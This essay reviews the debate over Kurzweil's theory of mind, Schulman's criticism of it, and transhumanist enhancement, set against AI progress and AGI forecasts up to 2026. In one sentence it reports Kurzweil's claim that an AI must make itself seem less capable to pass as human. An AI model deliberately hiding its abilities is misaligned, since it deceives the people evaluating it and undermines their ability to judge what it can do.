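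A hidden Markov model has much more trouble with this. Everything it remembers about the earlier text is contained in which one of its hidden states it currently occupies. To keep track of 30 separate yes-or-no facts, it would need a different state for every combination:

2<sup>30</sup> = 1,073,741,824

A hierarchy like Kurzweil's organizes the states into levels and makes them easier to learn, but the model is still in a single combined state at any moment. This is workable for the letters of "apple" but not for a long conversation.

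### Why Schulman gave up deep skepticism

Schulman gives seven reasons for thinking the new systems were different. The main one is generality. Nobody could tweak Tesla's driving software to pass a medical school entrance exam, but GPT-4 scored around the 80th or 90th percentile on nearly every major academic test, and it could also explain green card applications in a Shakespearean sonnet written in 1990s valley-girl slang. It handled natural language and unstated context, as the president and raincoat examples show, and it was responsive. In 2006 Mark Halpern had argued in The New Atlantis that the sign of thinking is a reply that shows an understanding of the previous remark, even if the reply is wrong, and that no computer came close to giving such replies. Schulman doubted that computers still fell so far short.

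His other reasons concern how the systems work and fail. ChatGPT seemed to have a flexible, implicit grasp of the world, acquired by a flexible, general method. The New York Times had trained tiny language models on a laptop in a few hours, one of them on Jane Austen, and Schulman thought their results were roughly comparable to ChatGPT's. Even the systems' mistakes seemed to him more like those of a foreign intelligence than of a broken program. This last reason is the weakest, because an extra finger in a generated picture might come from a foreign intelligence that is still learning or from a program that has learned how hands look but not how many fingers they have.

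He also rejects the description of ChatGPT as "glorified autocomplete," because ChatGPT can take more into account for each prediction than older software could. The older software predicted the next character or two, added it to the text and started over, and ChatGPT does much the same with slightly larger pieces of text. To predict "5'11"" after the question about JFK, a system somehow has to get from Kennedy to 1917 to Wilson, and whether that is called autocomplete doesn't matter much.

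Schulman still insists that transformers have no consciousness, and he infers from this that they are not fully intelligent. He offers no argument that they lack consciousness, although in 2009 he wrote that nobody could be sure whether a program able to hold a full conversation was conscious. The inference also changes the standard he used against Kurzweil in 2013, when he listed general intelligence and creativity as failures separate from the lack of sentience. The 2013 standard is more useful here, because if intelligence requires consciousness, no result could show that a machine is intelligent.

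### Whether AI can make anything new

The New Atlantis soon published a much less favorable view, Meghan Houser's *AI Is a Hall of Mirrors*, in its Spring 2024 issue. The essay starts from a promise by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI would eventually discover new knowledge for its users. Houser thinks chatbots only recombine what people have already said and made. When someone used AI to show "the rest of the Mona Lisa," it produced a mountain, a river and some clouds. AI can't show people anything truly new, she writes, "because it's not built that way."

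Houser also argues that someone who follows a search result reaches a page that another person thought worth writing, even if that person was running a scam, whereas a chatbot's user is alone and gets knowledge that no person has.

Her claim about novelty has not held up. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day, and it passed. By Williams's count, OpenAI had released 706 significant results at once in October. These results could not have been copied from existing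 text because they had not been written before.

It is harder to say whether the Riemann proof is creative in a richer sense. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, had said in March that people prize the problem partly because solving it would probably take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The proof may contain one, but it is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, it ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop." Mathematicians are also working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Houser could fairly say that Masullo's draft lets readers learn from another mind, while Alpöge's proof has so far given them mostly the result.

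### General, but uneven

Tests of generality give mixed results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model in unfamiliar environments and measures how efficiently it learns to solve them. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said the model beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96 percent of the levels. These results suggest the model is far more adaptable than the textbook pattern matcher that broke whenever Schulman adjusted it.

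Ordinary office work has proved harder. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades them as it would grade an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models averaged 65 percent in October. They suggest that benchmarks make AI look more capable than it is at real work, partly because designers favor tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks. In November Epoch tested six models, including newer ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that led Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

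This looks more like a shortage of skill and judgment than a lack of generality. A system that attempts graphic design, research planning and number theory is general in the sense Schulman meant in 2013, even if an employer would reject much of its work. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the writer Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI," and "jagged" seems about right. Williams raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

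### Who was right

Kurzweil was closer to right than Schulman or Marcus on the biggest question, how far learned patterns could go. Schulman wrote only that such techniques had "yet to" produce general intelligence, which was true, but he clearly took their long record as a sign that they wouldn't. Kurzweil expected one general learning method to take machines from letters to abstract ideas, largely through reading.

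However, Kurzweil backed the wrong method. In the book he was unimpressed by neural networks and preferred the hidden Markov models he knew from his own products. He adjusted quickly, and in a 2013 interview that Knowen's *Ray Kurzweil* reproduces, he described deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, as what he "would call hierarchical learning." His approach and deep learning both build complex patterns out of simple ones. But a transformer has no module of 100 neurons assigned to "apple," and its designers didn't develop it by improving Kurzweil's models.

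Part of Marcus's argument also still holds. The network that helped find the Riemann proof needed Lean to verify the proof, and Lean works by explicit logic, as Cyc does. Kurzweil himself wanted to combine learned patterns with exact, hand-built systems such as WolframAlpha, so he and Marcus were closer on this than the review suggests.

Schulman's review holds up best on language. Kurzweil's system would have needed networks already trained on sentence structure before it could read. Language models start without such networks and learn grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning by predicting text. Their success suggests that language contains far more of human thought than it would if words were only labels for finished ideas. It doesn't show that language constitutes experience, because the models may have no experience at all.

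The success of transformers also does not strengthen Kurzweil's claim about the brain. Marcus quotes him as arguing that his methods must be mathematically equivalent to the biology to a high degree of precision, or they wouldn't work so well. Transformers work much better than hidden Markov models. By Kurzweil's reasoning, the brain would have to be equivalent to a transformer, and he would have been wrong about the neocortex.

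## Human nature, enhancement and The New Atlantis's criticism of the Singularity

Schulman's moral argument doesn't depend on whether Kurzweil is right about the neocortex. Kurzweil wants to use his theory to improve people as well as to build machines. He expects biotechnology to extend life indefinitely while implants strengthen the brain and gradually replace it. Schulman objects that the people planning this understand very little of what they are changing.

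Schulman's main evidence is the way Kurzweil writes about love. As Schulman reports in The American Conservative, Kurzweil describes attraction as a "program" and love as something that evolved to serve the neocortex, and he attributes euphoria and yearning to "high levels of dopamine and norepinephrine." Kurzweil suggests that subjective experience hardly matters to an explanation of thought, yet he promises people more intense feelings than they can imagine. Schulman takes an example from Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, in which tiny robots in the nervous system would feed every sense the signals of having sex with a favorite celebrity.

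### Explaining love and wanting more of it

Kurzweil believes that brain chemistry explains yearning and that yearning is well worth having. Schulman calls this combination "the kicker," and it is odd, but the two beliefs are consistent. An anesthetist can likewise explain pain by nerve signals without describing how it feels, even though the job exists because pain feels bad.

Kurzweil does something like this in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* quotes him explaining grief as the output of neocortical modules that once enjoyed the dead person's company. In the next sentence he writes that death takes away "all the things that in my view give life meaning."

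Engineers can build an implant that sends signals into a living brain without a theory of experience, because the brain turns the signals into experience. But unless we know what produces experience, we can't promise that a replacement for the brain will have any. In 2024 Kurzweil wrote that consciousness "likely" comes from how the brain arranges information, and that finding out how closely a machine must copy a brain would be a major research project of the next two decades. On that schedule, the answer would come about a year before he expects the Singularity.

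The chemical explanation also leaves out the other person. The celebrity in the simulation isn't there and doesn't know about it. Some people might not mind that in a sexual fantasy, but someone in love usually wants to be loved back, and an account of dopamine in one brain gives no reason to care whether that happens. This is probably the best version of Schulman's complaint, though he makes it only as a joke: "What's love got to do with it?" In 2024, Kurzweil listed expressing love and sharing humor among the things he wants more of, and both usually require another person.

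### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil has repeatedly said that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do," according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). He also says that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI.

He bases these dates on the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, complained that people misunderstand the future because they expect it to resemble the present. In his account, progress speeds up because engineers use each generation of tools to design the next. Any one technology improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and a new one takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. Joined together, these curves make one that keeps rising exponentially. The New Republic puts the total gain in computing at 20 quadrillion times in 80 years, which works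 out as follows:

log<sub>2</sub>(2 × 10<sup>16</sup>) ≈ 54 doublings

80 years ÷ 54 ≈ 1.5 years per doubling

McGinn objected in "Homunculism" that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is not a law, only a lucky historical fact about the twentieth century. He is right that it isn't a law, because a law of nature would specify the conditions under which the growth must continue. Kurzweil has only a record of past growth, and growth that will later level off can look exponential at first. According to Searle's review in The New York Review of Books, Kurzweil expected silicon chips to reach their limits around 2020 and another technology to take over "without missing a beat." AI still runs on silicon chips in 2026, although computing has kept getting cheaper. Eighty years of growth is a reasonable basis for a forecast, but it doesn't justify Kurzweil's claim that the Singularity is inevitable.

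A bigger problem is that the law is about computing power, which by Kurzweil's own figures was already sufficient in 2012. The 2029 date also requires someone to find the right software in time, and the curve doesn't show when that will happen.

Kurzweil graded 147 of his predictions from the 1990s and judged 86 percent of them correct or essentially correct, as Prospect noted with some amusement. But the successes that Reason's *Here Comes Artificial Intelligence* mentions, such as lighter portable computers and wider use of cloud computing, follow much more directly from better hardware than an artificial mind would.

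### The 2029 date in late 2026

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who co-founded Google DeepMind and work there, now give dates close to Kurzweil's for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company is trying to build. Hassabis, who defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, expects it within two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Legg gives a provisional 65 percent chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

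The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had been more doubtful, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that he now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil expects slower progress. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

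Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI is now an ordinary forecast, though perhaps slightly early for the strongest definitions. Whether he is right will depend partly on which of his milestones people use. In 1999 he predicted only that a machine would pass a basic Turing test by 2029, and in his 2024 book he says an AI already has to make itself seem less capable to pass as human. By that standard he was too cautious. An AI that can do everything any person can do is a much harder target, and current models still fall short on ordinary office work. These forecasts are also of little use in judging his prediction that people will merge with AI by 2045, since that would require machines that can work safely inside a living brain.

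### Would success be good?

Schulman ends the review by supposing that transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, achieve some of their goals. Some critics fear that the results will differ from the plan. Schulman shares this worry but asks whether anyone should feel better if the new human nature turns out "just as they describe it." He doesn't answer, but he clearly thinks they shouldn't.

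Advances in AI weaken doubts that the Singularity will come, and Schulman had given up much of his own skepticism about AI by 2023. These advances do much less to weaken doubts that the Singularity would be good, and may make those doubts more pressing.

*The New Atlantis* started a blog called Futurisms in 2009, with Schulman and Charles T. Rubin, a political scientist at Duquesne University, as lead authors. In the opening post, *Introducing Futurisms*, Adam Keiper separated two doubts about the futurists. He thought many of their technical claims were closer to wishes than to assessments of what is possible. "More importantly," he wrote, they had a "shallow, solipsistic, and utopian" understanding of the person and of political community. He conceded that the movement was small, but thought even a few of its successes could disrupt human life. Kyle Munkittrick, a transhumanist, found the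 blog refreshing to argue with. He wrote that nearly every post made him bang his head against his desk, out of respect rather than fury.

Schulman's first assignment for the blog was the Singularity Summit in New York that October. In his report for The New Atlantis (2009), he describes Kurzweil rambling through familiar material and running twenty minutes over. Kurzweil mentioned that he was working on a book about how the mind works and how to build one, so Schulman evidently heard about *How to Create a Mind* three years before it came out. Kurzweil also rejected the view that philosophical questions are unimportant, because accepting it would mean throwing out our whole moral system. The remark is evidence that he cares about such questions, although Schulman responded to it mostly with sarcasm.

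In a piece for WashingtonPost.com, which The New Atlantis excerpted, Schulman wrote that it was important to ask why people find the vision so compelling "even if it doesn't come to pass." He thought its appeal lay in doing away with the human condition.

### Rubin's case against post-human life

The journal had already published its fullest answer to Schulman's closing question, Rubin's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, in its first issue in Spring 2003. Rubin criticizes those who want intelligent machines to succeed humanity, including Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, and calls them "extinctionists." He refuses to rely on technical obstacles, because that would mean betting on the limits of human ingenuity.

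Rubin argues roughly as follows:

1. To make post-human life attractive, its supporters have to describe it as satisfying human wishes, such as the wish not to die.
2. Those wishes come from having a body that ages and fails.
3. A mind running as software would have a different sense of time, a memory that never lost anything, and abilities no human has. It might not share the wishes at all.
4. The people who wanted these goods would therefore be gone, and their successors might have no use for them.

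Moravec partly agrees. He wrote that moving a mind into a machine would only "temporarily coddle" people's sentimentality, since each immortal would eventually become a completely changed being.

Rubin's own analogy weakens his argument. He compares the link between a person and a machine successor to the link between a baby and the adult he becomes. But a baby can't understand most of what makes adult life good, and hardly anyone thinks growing up is bad for the baby. Rubin could answer that parents have experienced adult life and can vouch for it, while nobody can vouch for post-human life. That is a good reason to avoid changes no one can undo, but it doesn't show that the changes would be bad.

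The argument also has little force against modest improvements. Someone who stays healthy until 130 would still be recognizably the same person, with the same friends and sense of humor. Rubin admits that there is no obvious line between fighting disease with chemicals and fighting it with nanotechnology.

Rubin returned to the subject in *The Rhetoric of Extinction* (Winter 2006), where he noticed how often people promoting these technologies say that nobody can stop them. Invention, he wrote, "has become the mother of necessity." If the Singularity is inevitable, there is little point in asking whether it would be good, which is one reason McGinn's objection to the word "law" matters. Rubin later wrote a book on the same theme, *Eclipse of Man*, which the journal's page for it describes as defending both the limitations and the dignity of our given nature.

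### Kurzweil's defense

Kurzweil thinks enhancement would let people live up to their own standards. The New Republic quotes his claim that merging with AI is "a means to a higher end." He says that once people have backed up their brains digitally, their behavior can match their values, their biology won't cut their lives short, and they "can be truly responsible" for who they are.

Enhancement could help people act as they already want to, which is a better reply to Schulman than the prospect of celebrity sex. Many people want to be patient with their children but lose their temper because they slept badly, and they might reasonably want a device that helped. But anyone who could edit their motives could also edit their values, and lowering a standard may be easier than meeting it. Other people could do the editing, too. The New Republic's reviewer thinks Kurzweil shows little suspicion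 of the states and companies that would pay for the technology. When Meta dropped a project that could predict with 97 percent accuracy which words users were thinking, Kurzweil was only disappointed.

His view of death is harder to rebut. He asks, "Why would anyone ever choose to die?" and maintains that most people who aren't in terrible pain prefer to live. Rubin's argument gives a person no reason to refuse another healthy decade, or another after that, as long as they remain much the same person.

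### Longing

Keiper and Schulman's *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence* (Summer 2011), a response to Rubin's essay on machine morality, is closer to the subject of the 2013 review. It criticizes theorists such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who hoped to design machines that would want to be good to people.

In Keiper and Schulman's example, a robot is babysitting a child who asks for ice cream. The robot should do what the child asks without causing harm, so it has to consider sugar, the dangers of too little fat, and whether the child has eaten dinner or is terribly sad. They conclude that more computing power can improve the robot's predictions but can't settle how much each outcome is worth. That seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who promises a machine that will always act well. It is less of a problem for a machine that only has to do the job, since human babysitters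 haven't settled these questions either.

They also argue that who a person is begins with longings, which themselves begin in the body's needs. A machine without longings much like ours could not understand us or be our friend. This helps explain why Schulman later picked out Kurzweil's remark about yearning. If longing helps make people who they are, adjusting it changes them as well as their mood. But that alone isn't an objection, because doctors already adjust brain chemistry, and some patients say treatment made them feel like themselves again.

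### The 2026 essay

In Summer 2026 *The New Atlantis* published *Offloading Ourselves*, a long essay on AI and human nature by Brian J. A. Boyd, with contributions by Bill Drexel and Matt Elmore. It is the founding document of the American Enterprise Institute's Council on AI Ethics, whose nineteen members include Schulman. Boyd states the council's opposition to Silicon Valley's transhuman and posthuman ideologies, which he sums up as "if you can't beat 'em, join 'em." He notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI has co-founded a company, Merge Labs, to merge humans with machines.

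Most of the essay is about chatbots people already use. One case comes close to what Schulman imagined in his closing question. Celeste, who is 66 and twice divorced, has a ChatGPT boyfriend named Max. She is happy, she can turn him off, and she doesn't have to pick up his socks. "Why should love be so hard and painful?" she asks her son, who thinks that working through disagreements is part of love. He is still uneasy, even though Max gives Celeste what she wants from him. Boyd thinks such unease deserves attention, though he grants that gut reactions may "provoke more than they prove."

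In a contrasting case, Hannah Alice Simon, a blind student at Notre Dame, uses an app that describes her surroundings and has ChatGPT write math problems in a form her screen reader can handle. Boyd worries a little about a society in which people need each other's kindness less, but he thinks many readers would find it churlish to object. Kurzweil's reading machine helped blind people in a similar way in the 1970s. The council therefore needs some way to distinguish technology that extends a person's abilities from technology that replaces them. Its founding document does not define human nature fully enough to make that distinction, and it leaves readers to decide what makes a relationship "right."
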